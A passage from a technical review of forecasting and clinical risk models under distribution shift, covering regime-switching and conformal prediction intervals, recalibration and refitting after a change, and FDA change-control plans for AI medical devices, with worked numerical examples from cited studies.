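| All-at-once model with the treatment list | 9.00 | 9.97 | 10.66 |
| DRIFT | 8.88 | 9.89 | 10.61 |

On average, DRIFT's error was 0.673%, or 0.07 mmHg, lower than the all-at-once model's. When the models were trained separately on eICU, a multi-hospital database, its error was 0.04 mmHg lower. Differences this small would not matter at the bedside. They also don't measure the value of the treatment information, because both models received it.

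To test whether the models used the list, the researchers swapped each patient's future vasopressor sequence for another patient's and left the true outcomes as they were. Many swaps left the sequence unchanged, often because neither patient received the drug. When a swap changed at least one hour, it raised DRIFT's error by 0.21 to 0.26 mmHg more than it raised the other model's. Almost all of the change in DRIFT's forecasts came after the hour when the two sequences diverged, as it should. With the true sequences, DRIFT was more accurate than the other model in these cases by 0.10 mmHg at 8 hours and 0.06 mmHg at 24 hours, with no clear difference at 48 hours.

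A model can respond strongly to the list and still be wrong, and a less accurate model in the comparison reacted to swaps more strongly than DRIFT did. In these tests, the models received the treatments that patients went on to get, including ones nobody had planned at the forecast origin. Doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is falling, so a start in hour five partly indicates that the pressure fell in hour four. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore come from hindsight.

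The same association could mislead a doctor who compares two plans. A model might forecast a lower blood pressure for the plan that includes a vasopressor, because the patients who got one in the past were sicker. Liu and colleagues do not claim to estimate treatment effects, and their list leaves out the dose and any other drugs. Conditioning on treatment is safest when staff have fixed the treatment in advance for reasons unrelated to the patient's next few hours, as with a scheduled operation.

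### Switching models

Sometimes staff can list the possible regimes but have no date for a move between them. A switching model has a separate set of dynamics for each regime and a probability of moving from one regime to another at each step. Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues (2025), in *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, trace these models to Hamilton's 1989 work in economics. The model forecasts as follows:

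1. Start with the current probability of each regime.
2. Use the switching probabilities to work out the probability of each regime at the next step.
3. Make a forecast for each regime and weight it by that probability.
4. When the new reading arrives, raise the probability of the regimes in which such a reading is likely.

Suppose blood pressure is near 80 mmHg in a stable regime and near 60 mmHg in a low one. Each minute, a stable patient has a 1% chance of dropping and a low patient has a 5% chance of recovering. A stable patient therefore has a 10% chance of being in the low regime 15 minutes later.

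With fixed switching probabilities, every stable patient gets the same 10% chance of low blood pressure in 15 minutes, even if some are at higher risk. The probabilities can instead depend on the patient's measurements. If deep anaesthesia raises the chance of a drop to 5% a minute, the chance of low pressure in 15 minutes rises to 40%. The forecast is then a 60% chance of about 80 mmHg and a 40% chance of about 60 mmHg.

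Okuyama and colleagues built a model of this kind for 119 mathematics students in Germany, who answered short surveys up to 50 times. The two regimes were intending and not intending to drop out, and the probability of switching between them depended on each student's changing feelings and mathematical skill. In simulations, the model forecast the regimes accurately, but the effects of a person's changing measurements on switching were hard to estimate. The model would need those effects to warn of a change in a particular patient. They are probably hard to estimate because each person rarely switches, and only 45 of the 119 students dropped out.

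Because a switching model learns the regimes in advance, it needs fewer readings to detect a change than a model that must also estimate the new level. This advantage disappears if the patient enters a regime that was not in the training data.

### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a series that tends to move before the one the model forecasts, as Covid-19 cases move before deaths. The mix of virus variants may be a leading indicator of cases.

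Suppose an old variant causes 900 cases a week and is shrinking by 30% a week, while a new one causes 100 cases and doubles every week. The total falls from 1,000 to 830 in the first week, stays nearly level at 841 in the second and reaches 1,109 in the third. A model that has only the totals would probably forecast a continued fall, although both variants are following steady trends.

Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, tested this for weekly cases in US states and Puerto Rico from June 2020 to December 2022. They used each of four trained models to forecast total cases both directly and by adding up forecasts for each variant. Adding up the variant forecasts was more accurate for all four models.

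The gain came mostly in the weeks around a peak and during the decline that followed, which is not what the example would suggest. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico, the forecasts from totals were flat or fell slightly, while the forecasts from variants correctly fell steeply. Before and during rises, the two approaches performed about equally, and forecasts from totals often had slightly lower absolute error. A new variant may cause too few cases in its first weeks to show a clear trend.

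The study used final data, and Osthus and colleagues note that delays in reporting variants would have prevented such forecasts at the time. Four of their eight combinations of model and input scored better than the Forecast Hub's ensemble, but the ensemble used provisional counts.

None of the models were trained on Covid-19 data. Some were trained on real records of other respiratory diseases, some on simulated outbreaks with competing variants, and some on both. The models trained on simulated outbreaks did better than those trained on real records, even with equal numbers of examples, and the models trained on both did best. A classifier trained to separate real from simulated series labelled over 90% of the Covid-19 series as simulated, so the simulations probably covered the new disease's patterns better than the old records did. Hindsight about Covid-19 may have influenced the simulator's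 design, but simulation can still give a model examples of a regime that has not yet occurred.

### Prediction intervals without a warning

If there is no warning of any kind, the forecast cannot anticipate the change, but its intervals can at least reflect the size of the model's past errors. Conformal prediction does this for any forecasting model. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the standard procedure:

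1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on a separate calibration set and record the size of each error.
3. For 90% intervals, find the error size that 90% of the calibration errors do not exceed. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Add and subtract that amount from each new forecast.

The new reading will fall inside the interval at least 90% of the time if the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The procedure needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the quality of the model.

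In the blood pressure example, one-minute forecasts from the 12-reading mean, with noise of 5 mmHg, have a cut-off of about 8.6 mmHg. The interval for 10:00 therefore runs from 71.4 to 88.6 and misses the reading of 60. Stocker and colleagues show that mild autocorrelation reduces coverage only slightly if the distribution stays the same. An abrupt shift reduces coverage much more, because the new errors come from a different distribution.

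One remedy, used in *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020), is to calculate the cut-off from only the most recent errors, but this helps slowly. Suppose the window holds the last 99 errors and every reading from 10:00 is exactly 60. The intervals miss the first six readings, while the cut-off grows only from 8.6 to about 10.5 mmHg. The misses end mainly because the forecast is catching up to the readings.

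Xu and Xie also point out that such coverage is an average. Blood pressure intervals can contain the true value for 90% of patients across all ages and still be too narrow for a particular patient. Calibrating separately for recognisable situations reduces this problem. In *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, a study of wearable sensors, the intervals were generally wider at night than in the day, probably because blood pressure varied more at night. Coverage was close to its target, but the test data came from the same distribution as the calibration data.

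### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after every reading. The method keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the target and determines the width of the next interval. The update is

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The table applies this to the drop at 10:00, with the calibration errors from the stable period.

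| Time | Forecast (mmHg) | Working miss rate | Interval | Result for a reading of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 80.0 | 0.10 | ± 8.6 | Miss |
| 10:01 | 78.3 | 0.055 | ± 10.0 | Miss |
| 10:02 | 76.7 | 0.01 | ± 13.4 | Miss |
| 10:03 | 75.0 | −0.035 | Unlimited | Hit |

When the working miss rate is below zero, the method gives an unlimited interval, because no finite interval can guarantee such a rate. The working rate takes seven hits to return to zero, so for seven minutes, until 10:09, staff get intervals that contain every possible blood pressure. By then the forecast is 65 mmHg, only 5 mmHg too high.

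A smaller step size avoids these swings but reacts more slowly. At 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used for daily stock-market data, it would take 23 misses in a row to push the working rate below zero. On the 12 stocks they tested, the method's coverage over two-year periods differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, while intervals with a fixed rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. A two-year average could still hide a run of misses in the first days of a crisis.

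*Assessing dengue forecasting methods* uses adaptive conformal intervals for dengue forecasts in Rio de Janeiro, so the method has already reached epidemic forecasting.

### Why a long-run guarantee allows failure at the change

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target whatever process generates the data. With a starting rate of 0.10, the gap after T readings is at most

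(0.9 + γ)/(γ × T)

For a step size of 0.05, the bound is 19/T, where T is the number of readings. Over a four-hour operation with 240 readings, the average miss rate must therefore be within 7.9 percentage points of 10%.

The guarantee does not restrict when the misses happen. A 10% miss rate allows 24 misses in the operation. If the intervals miss six readings at each of four abrupt pressure changes and none in between, they still meet their target. A useless method that gave an unlimited interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would meet it too.

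Longer horizons make this worse. With forecasts six minutes ahead, the intervals for 10:00 to 10:05 use only readings from 9:59 or earlier, so feedback from the low readings could not have widened them.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. The 2021 paper had a similar result that held only if the size of the shift was known, the data came from a hidden Markov model (a kind of switching model) and the forecasting model was not refitted. The later result drops all three conditions. It still applies to a period as a whole, so it does not guarantee coverage of the first reading after a drop.

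### Conformal intervals for each regime

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, combine a switching model with adaptive conformal inference. Their algorithm, CPTC, keeps a separate list of past errors and a separate working miss rate for each regime. At each step it does the following:

1. The switching model gives a probability for each regime.
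2. CPTC makes a forecast and an interval for each possible regime, using that regime's own errors and miss rate.
3. It takes the most probable regimes until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and combines their intervals.
4. After the reading arrives, it picks a regime at random according to the probabilities, then updates that regime's error list and miss rate.

Suppose the interval is 71 to 89 mmHg for the stable regime and 48 to 72 mmHg for the low one. If the stable regime has a probability of 95% and the low regime 5%, CPTC uses only the stable interval. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, it combines both into an interval of 48 to 89 mmHg. A reading of 60 mmHg at 10:00 falls inside the interval only if the switching model had already given the low regime a probability above 10%.

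The long-run guarantee resembles that of Gibbs and Candès. Sun and Yu's proof assumes that the shares of time in each actual and predicted regime converge, although they say the guarantee does not require stationarity or accurate regime predictions. That assumption may be reasonable for day and night, but not for a patient who collapses once or a hospital that permanently changes its record system.

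CPTC provably adapts faster than the ordinary adaptive method when a change coincides with a predicted switch, because earlier visits to the new regime have already brought its miss rate close to the best value. At a patient's first drop in pressure there are no earlier visits, so CPTC lacks this advantage unless the developers have calibrated the low regime on other patients.

The table compares the two methods on Sun and Yu's six datasets, with a target of 90%. Widths are comparable only within a row.

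| Dataset | Adaptive method: coverage | Adaptive method: average width | CPTC: coverage | CPTC: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bouncing ball, noisy readings | 89.8% | 3.85 | 90.2% | 3.71 |
| Simulated bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 2.27 | 90.5% | 1.76 |
| Simulated system with three regimes | 89.9% | 6.40 | 95.0% | 2.45 |
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.81 | 92.4% | 7.92 |
| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 45.74 | 91.2% | 139.75 |
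| Movements of dancing honey bees | 86.3% | 4.79 | 92.6% | 0.79 |

Sun and Yu count any coverage below 90% as a failure, but the adaptive method fell short by more than one percentage point only on the bee data. CPTC's benefit is clearer in the width of its intervals, which were narrower on five datasets, sometimes by a lot. On the electricity data, though, they were three times as wide, and widths varied enormously between series. Plots of example series show steadier coverage around changes with CPTC, but the table averages over whole series, so it doesn't show how often each method missed just after a change.

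Sun and Yu also replaced some of the correct regime labels in the simulated data with wrong ones. Even with half of the labels wrong, coverage changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, while the intervals grew by 4% to 11%. Sun and Yu take this as evidence that the method is robust. But the bouncing ball has only two regimes, up and down, so labels that are wrong half the time are presumably no better than random. If average coverage is the same with random labels, it is not evidence that the regime predictions helped at the changes.

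Sun and Yu did not test CPTC on clinical data. The nearest clinical test is in *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (Lu, Findling and colleagues, 2025), which puts adaptive conformal intervals around a neural switching model. One of its datasets was a sleep apnoea recording with 2,000 readings, half a second apart. The switching model's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of readings and were 6% narrower than those of the next best model. All five models had coverage between 89.8% and 90.4%, and each forecast reached only half a second ahead. Lu and colleagues caution that the coverage guarantee does not hold within each regime and that the intervals take a short time to adapt after a sudden shift.

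*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) gives more weight to past errors from regimes similar to the current one and adjusts the miss rate after each forecast. In its tests on inflation, energy and financial data, a competing method that adapts without regimes gave the narrowest intervals.

For sudden falls in blood pressure, the main obstacle is probably predicting the regime. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, bedside waveforms predicted a steepening fall in pressure with an AUROC of only about 0.55. With inputs that weak, a switching model would rarely give the low regime more than a 10% probability before the fall, so CPTC would usually leave that regime out of the interval.

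## How to correct a model after a change

Once staff find a change, they can respond in five ways. The table lists them in roughly the order to consider them.

| Correction | When it fits | New outcomes needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | The records have changed but the patients have not | None | Does not help if patients or their care have changed |
| Suspend the model | Its advice may be harmful and nobody has found the cause | None | Staff lose the model's benefit |
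| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | About 100 cases | Cannot restore a lost ranking |
| Refit on new data | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Many | Wastes what old data could add |
| Transfer from the old model | Only part of the relation has changed, or new data are scarce | Fewer than for refitting | Harder to build and check |

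### Repair, suspension and recalibration

Repairing the data comes before refitting the model, because a model refitted on faulty data learns the fault. A pipeline failure at the Mayo Clinic cut off patients' earlier records. A model refitted on that month's data would have been fitted to patients with missing histories, and its predictions would have been wrong again once engineers fixed the pipeline. Many repairs are simple, such as mapping the two item numbers for heart rate in the Boston records to a single input. Dropping an unstable input can also work, as dropping diagnosis codes did for the Boston sepsis network.

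Suspending a model is quick, and it suits cases like the University of Michigan's sepsis model in April 2020, when false alerts rose because of a new disease. But a useful model can appear inaccurate when staff act on its advice, preventing the outcomes it predicted. Switching off the model in the earlier example would bring back the 30 complications it had helped to prevent.

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. The usual form works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p:

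new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If the odds of a complication have risen by half for every type of patient, b is 1 and a is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A predicted risk of 2% becomes 3%, and a risk of 10% becomes 14.3%. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Estimating only the intercept a takes little data. For a rare outcome, its standard error is about 1/√(number of cases), so 100 cases are enough to estimate the odds to within about 20%. Refitting a model with hundreds of coefficients takes far more. Recalibration would suit the admission model near Perth, whose AUROC held steady while its calibration worsened. It would not have fixed the Boston sepsis network, which was barely better than chance after the change of codes.

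### How much old data to keep

Refitting raises the question of whether to include data from before the change. Old data are biased, but leaving them out makes the estimate noisier. The simplest case is estimating a mean from n new and m old observations, when the old mean differs from the new one by a fixed shift. Old observations make up a share m/(n + m) of the average, so they pull it off by that share of the shift. The expected squared error is

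(m × shift/(n + m))² + variance/(n + m)

With five new observations, a shift of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the errors are as follows.

| Old observations kept | Error from bias | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.227 | 0.010 | 0.236 |

Three old observations cut the error by a fifth, 20 make no difference and 100 do harm. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best number to keep:

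m = c × n/(n − c), where c = variance/(2 × shift²)

Here c is 2 and the best m is 3.3. If n is no larger than c, keeping all the old data is best. In the blood pressure example, where the noise is 5 mmHg, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is a drop of 2.5 mmHg. For a drop of 20 mmHg, c is 0.03, and even one old reading increases the error.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) analyses this trade-off for regression models and proves that the best share of old data is larger when the shift is small, when few new data have arrived, and when the noise has increased at the change. Old data are more informative when they are less noisy. In the example, if the old observations had a variance of 0.25, keeping four of them would cut the error to 0.123. If they had a variance of 4, keeping even one would raise it to 0.257.

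The formula requires the size of the shift, which is hard to estimate when new data are scarce. The mean of five new observations has a standard error of 0.45, almost as large as the shift of 0.5. The date of the change is also uncertain. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of 100 observations with a small change after the 25th, the estimated date was, on average, the 16th observation.

They therefore compared several practical methods. One estimates the best share of old data from a formula like the one above. It generally did slightly worse than discarding all data from before the estimated change, because errors in the estimated date and size of the change carried over into the share. Another method fits the model on windows of many different lengths and averages the forecasts, without looking for a change. This did particularly well after small changes, but estimating the date first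 was better after large changes, which are easier to date. When only the noise changed, using all the data was generally best.

Old data can become relevant again if an earlier regime returns. In *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the whole history, then retrained its last layer on windows that an algorithm drew mostly from the past stretches that best helped to predict the most recent data. Across five datasets, including Covid-19 deaths, this lowered the error by an average of 8.4% compared with the original network. Retraining the same layer on windows drawn evenly from the whole history lowered it by 6.7%, so choosing the stretches added little on average. The method also assumes that the most recent data come from the regime to be forecast, so it cannot help until some data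 from after the change are available.

### How much new data a refit needs

If a hospital refits too early, the model learns noise. If it waits too long, staff work with an outdated model in the meantime. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that decides when enough data have arrived, without training the model itself. After an alarm, it repeats these steps for each new reading:

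1. Compare the previous reading with all earlier ones since the alarm, and give similar ones more weight.
2. Check that enough similar readings exist. The effective number is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), and it must exceed a multiple of the number of variables plus one.
3. Predict the new reading with a small weighted regression. Do this several times, from equal weights for all readings to weights concentrated on the most similar ones.
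4. Add each version's error to its running total. If the total never rises as the weights become more concentrated, start the refit.

The effective number of readings falls quickly when a few have most of the weight. Ten readings with equal weights count as ten, but one reading with a weight of 1 and nine with a weight of 0.1 each count as 3.3.

In many systems, similar states lead to similar next states. If the closest matches to the current state predict better than the whole set, the data are probably dense enough to show how the new regime behaves.

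Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on human motion recordings, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and simulated chaotic systems. They compared it with refitting after a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings. No fixed number was best on every dataset. For a small neural network, for example, 512 readings gave the lowest error on the chemical plant and the highest on the motion recordings. CALIPER's error was usually close to that of the best fixed number, which would not have been known in advance.

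Refitting also mostly beat updating the model a little with every reading. On the chaotic systems, the small network's mean squared error was 0.43 to 0.47 with CALIPER and 71.75 with continuous updating, so the continuous updates probably became unstable. For a transformer on the car data, continuous updating was slightly better.

None of the data were clinical, and vital signs may not suit the test. If a patient's pressure only scatters around a fixed level, the closest past readings predict no better than all of them, and using fewer readings adds noise. CALIPER might then wait much longer than the few minutes needed to estimate the new level. It also refits only on data from after the alarm, which the calculation above suggests is wasteful after a small change.

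### Cuff re-calibration

For an individual patient, a new measurement can replace refitting the model. Blood pressure estimates from wearable light sensors drift from the true value, and a cuff reading corrects them. This cuff re-calibration is different from recalibrating predicted risks. Tae and colleagues, who found larger errors in unstable intervals, also tested whether taking extra cuff readings at change points helps.

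The researchers used two models. TTC (test-time calibration) adjusts its parameters to each patient's reference readings. PPG2BP-Net keeps its parameters fixed and takes a recent reference reading as an extra input. Both started with a reading every two hours. The researchers then added readings at change points that PELT had found in hindsight, at the same number of random times, or at points chosen by the rule that marks any movement of more than 10 mmHg. The table gives the mean absolute error for systolic pressure, in mmHg.

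| Reference readings | Readings per recording | TTC | PPG2BP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 3.3 | 11.28 | 9.33 |
| Plus movements over 10 mmHg | 17.4 | 9.89 | 8.05 |
| Plus random times | 9.9 | 9.27 | 7.44 |
| Plus change points found in hindsight | 9.8 | 8.97 | 5.84 |

The readings at random times show how much of the gain comes from having more readings. For TTC, the error fell by 2.31 mmHg, of which 2.01 came from the extra readings and 0.30 (13%) from their timing. For PPG2BP-Net, it fell by 3.49 mmHg, of which 1.89 came from the extra readings and 1.60 (46%) from their timing.

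The 10 mmHg rule used the most readings but produced the smallest gain, probably because most of those readings came from a few patients with variable pressure.

A model used at the bedside cannot rely on hindsight, so the researchers also built an online detector that uses only the light signal. They trained a network to give similar outputs for signals from the same pressure regime. The detector compares each ten-second segment with the average for the current regime and raises an alarm after five dissimilar segments in a row, so it detects a change at least about 50 seconds late. Its AUROC was about 0.73.

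| Reference readings | Readings per recording | TTC | PPG2BP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 3.3 | 11.28 | 9.33 |
| Plus random times | 8.8 | 9.52 | 7.60 |
| Plus online alarms | 8.8 | 9.24 | 7.27 |

When the detector had to find the changes itself, timing accounted for 0.28 mmHg of the 2.04 mmHg gain for TTC and 0.33 mmHg of the 2.06 mmHg gain for PPG2BP-Net, about 15% in each case. PPG2BP-Net lost most of the advantage it had gained from well-timed readings.

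Using a poor detector to time readings can be worse than taking them at random times. When the researchers replaced their detector with a simple classifier whose AUROC was 0.53, PPG2BP-Net's error was 8.31 mmHg with 12.3 readings per recording. Readings at random times, which are spread over the recording, gave an error of 7.60 mmHg with only 8.8 per recording.

A gain of 0.3 mmHg may also be within the noise. In unstable intervals, PPG2BP-Net's error with random readings was 9.10 mmHg in one comparison and 8.06 in the other, although the second used fewer readings. Something other than the number of readings, perhaps their timing, can evidently change the error by 1 mmHg. In the same intervals, using change points found in hindsight reduced the error to 6.73, and this larger difference is less likely to be noise.

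The reference readings came from an arterial line, which is more accurate than a cuff, so real cuff readings would probably correct the models less well. For now, a ward that can take six more readings per patient would get most of the benefit by taking readings more often. In the study, shortening the two-hour schedule reduced the error, and readings at change points reduced it further at every interval tested.

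The researchers also tried to prevent errors by balancing stable and unstable segments in the training data. In unstable intervals, systolic error fell by 0.08 to 1.43 mmHg for all four models that work without cuff readings, but diastolic error rose for three of them, by up to 1.22 mmHg. Over whole recordings, systolic error fell for two models and rose for two. Balancing overrepresents extreme pressures, so the systolic gain may come from more extreme estimates rather than better handling of changes.

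### Robust training or newer data

A hospital would save a lot of work if it could train a model once and later changes did little harm to its predictions. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, compared methods designed for this with simply training on newer data. They used intensive-care records from the Boston hospital in four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, their neural networks predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

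The networks trained on 2008–2010 data lost the most performance over time on sepsis, where the AUROC fell by up to 0.090 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). Predictions of long stays also clearly deteriorated, while predictions of death and ventilation changed less.

The robust methods used the 2008–2016 data and treated each period as a separate environment. Some searched for patterns that predict equally well in every period. Others trained the network to represent patients from different periods in the same way, and one gave more weight to whichever period it predicted worst. Some versions also used up to 1,500 patient records from 2017–2019 without the outcomes, the kind of data a hospital might have soon after a change.

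None of the robust methods reliably beat ordinary training on the same 2008–2016 data. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse. Tuning tended to choose settings at which the methods had little effect, and stronger settings did not help.

Newer data helped. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 gave an AUROC up to 0.049 higher than training on 2008–2010 alone, though part of that gain may come from having more patients. Networks trained on 2017–2019 did better still on most comparisons, by up to 0.071, even with fewer than half as many patients as the 2008–2016 networks. That last comparison is a best case, because a hospital would not have the 2017–2019 outcomes until the period was over.

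Guo and colleagues illustrated the sepsis results with a ward of 100 new patients in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alert set at a predicted risk of 10%.

| Training data | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, as expected from tests in 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ordinary training | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 plus 1,500 records without outcomes, robust training | 3 | 28 |
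| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Even the largest shift in the study therefore added one missed case and seven false alarms per 100 patients. The last row is not better on both counts because a fixed cut-off of 10% produces a different balance of misses and false alarms for each network.

The failure of the robust methods fits the earlier finding that changes in testing habits moved the recorded start of sepsis at this hospital. Methods that rely on records without outcomes cannot detect a change in the label, so they could not have corrected for it.

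Very frequent refitting may add little. In the hospital near Perth, Williams and colleagues found that refitting the admission model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, while refitting every three months raised it to 0.892.

### Transfer from the old model

*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) combined an old model with a new one to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. The share of patients with the condition fell from 16.9% to 12.8% between 2010 and 2017.

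Their models use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they did the following:

1. Take a model trained on 2010–2011 and continue its training on the new year's data.
2. Train a second model from scratch on the new year's data alone.
3. Fit a logistic regression that combines the two models' predictions, which sets how much each one counts.

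They tested this combination against the unchanged old model and the model trained from scratch. To imitate a hospital that is still collecting data, they repeated the test with only a quarter or half of each year's training patients.

With a quarter of the data, the old model predicted any kidney injury better than the new one from 2012 to 2014 and worse from 2015 to 2017. With all the data, the new model was better in every year. The calculation of old and new observations has the same trade-off.

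The effect is stronger for severe kidney injury. About 170 patients had it in 2012, so a quarter of the training data held only about 34 cases. With that little data, the model trained from scratch did clearly worse than the old one from 2012 to 2014, and even with all the data it only matched the old one.

The combination had the highest AUROC in every test. Its average advantage was a few hundredths, but the reported figures conflict. With all the data, the paper reports a gain of 0.04 over the new model and 0.02 over the old one. The new model had a higher AUROC than the old one in every year, so the two numbers may have been swapped. Zhang and colleagues also split each year's patients at random, so the models learned from patients admitted as late as those in the test. They did not compare the combination with plain recalibration, which might have corrected for much of the fall in frequency,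 though not for any loss of AUROC.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* aims at the next change as well as the last one. In this paper, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a method called ADAPT, which works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form mixtures of these models, and keep the ones that still predict reasonably well on current patients whose data the fitting did not use. These are the plausible futures.
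3. Choose the model whose error would be smallest in the worst of these futures.

A hospital needs only the old models' coefficients for this, not the old patients' records. The second step matters because guarding against every past year would make the model too cautious.

The researchers predicted suicide attempts within a year of a visit for patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020, which included the change of diagnosis codes and the start of the pandemic. They measured a model's ageing as the share of its advantage over chance that it had lost compared with a freshly trained model. For example, if a fresh model has an AUROC of 0.80, its advantage over chance (0.50) is 0.30, so an older model with an AUROC of 0.77 has lost 0.03 of that, or 10%.

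| Model | Average AUROC in its own year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.65% |
| All past data pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM (pulls the current model towards similar past ones) | 0.794 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% |
| Maximin (guards against the worst of all past years) | 0.730 | 5.16% |

After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.57% and the pooled model 5.14%. Maximin declined slowly, but it started so low that ADAPT was still well ahead. When the researchers moved the models to Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again did best, with a same-year AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.821 for TransGLM. ADAPT may decline slowly because its coefficients barely changed from year to year, so it was relying on risk factors that last.

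The researchers helped ADAPT by grouping old and new diagnosis codes into the same clinical categories before any training, which removed the raw change in codes from the models' input. The evaluation reported only AUROC and used 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, which is far from the true ratio, so the predicted risks would need recalibration before use. The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of past years, and Xiong and colleagues say that a new pandemic would need other measures.

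The results of Guo and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues on robust training seem to conflict, which may be because they compared different kinds of method. ADAPT uses outcomes from the current year and keeps its predictions close to them, whereas the methods in the sepsis study had no outcomes from the test period. Nobody has run both kinds of method on the same task, so this explanation is a guess.

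### Updating a model that has changed care

If staff act on a model's predictions, refitting trains it on outcomes that the treatment has already changed. In the earlier example, treatment cut the risk of 100 flagged patients from 40% to 10%, and the other 900 had a 5% risk. Suppose staff treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the hospital refits the model every year on the previous year's outcomes.

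| Year | Risk the model predicts for the 100 patients | What staff do | Complications among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Treat them | 55 |
| 2 | 10% | Give standard care | 85 |
| 3 | 40% | Treat them | 55 |

The model refit after year 1 is accurate for year 1 but causes 30 complications in year 2. Refitting after year 2 corrects the error, and then the cycle repeats.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation to measure such effects on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation varied how often doctors followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. In every scenario, the researchers set the models to catch 90% of cases and measured how well the models avoided false alarms.

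Vaid and colleagues found that, after a single refit, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A new death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital built it after staff had begun to use a kidney-injury model, because preventing kidney injury also changes who dies. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers conclude that no updating method works in all circumstances and that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions.

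Such records would let a refit include the treatment as an input and predict the risk without it. This works only if some high-risk patients go untreated, and it has the same problem as monitoring untreated patients, because doctors choose whom to treat. If staff treat every flagged patient, the new data contain no information about these patients' risk without treatment. The only source is then data from before the hospital adopted the model, which is another reason to keep old data.

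These results come from simulations in which the researchers had to assume how doctors respond, and the range from 9% to 39% mostly reflects those assumptions. The mechanism requires only an effective treatment and staff who follow the advice.

### US rules on planned updates

In the United States, an update to an AI model that counts as a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way for manufacturers to avoid this for changes they can foresee. With its original application, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes which modifications it will make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application.

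Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that plans are possible in all three main routes to the market: premarket approval, 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification. The guidance, which the FDA issued on 18 August 2025, also covers labelling, quality systems and the cases in which a modification still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

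A plan suits corrections that follow a fixed procedure, such as recalibrating every six months on the latest 100 cases. It suits a sudden new disease less well, because the manufacturer has to describe the change in advance. The plan's assessment also needs care. In the example of yearly refits, a test on recent patients would have approved the harmful update after year 1, because the refitted model matched that year's outcomes better than the old one.
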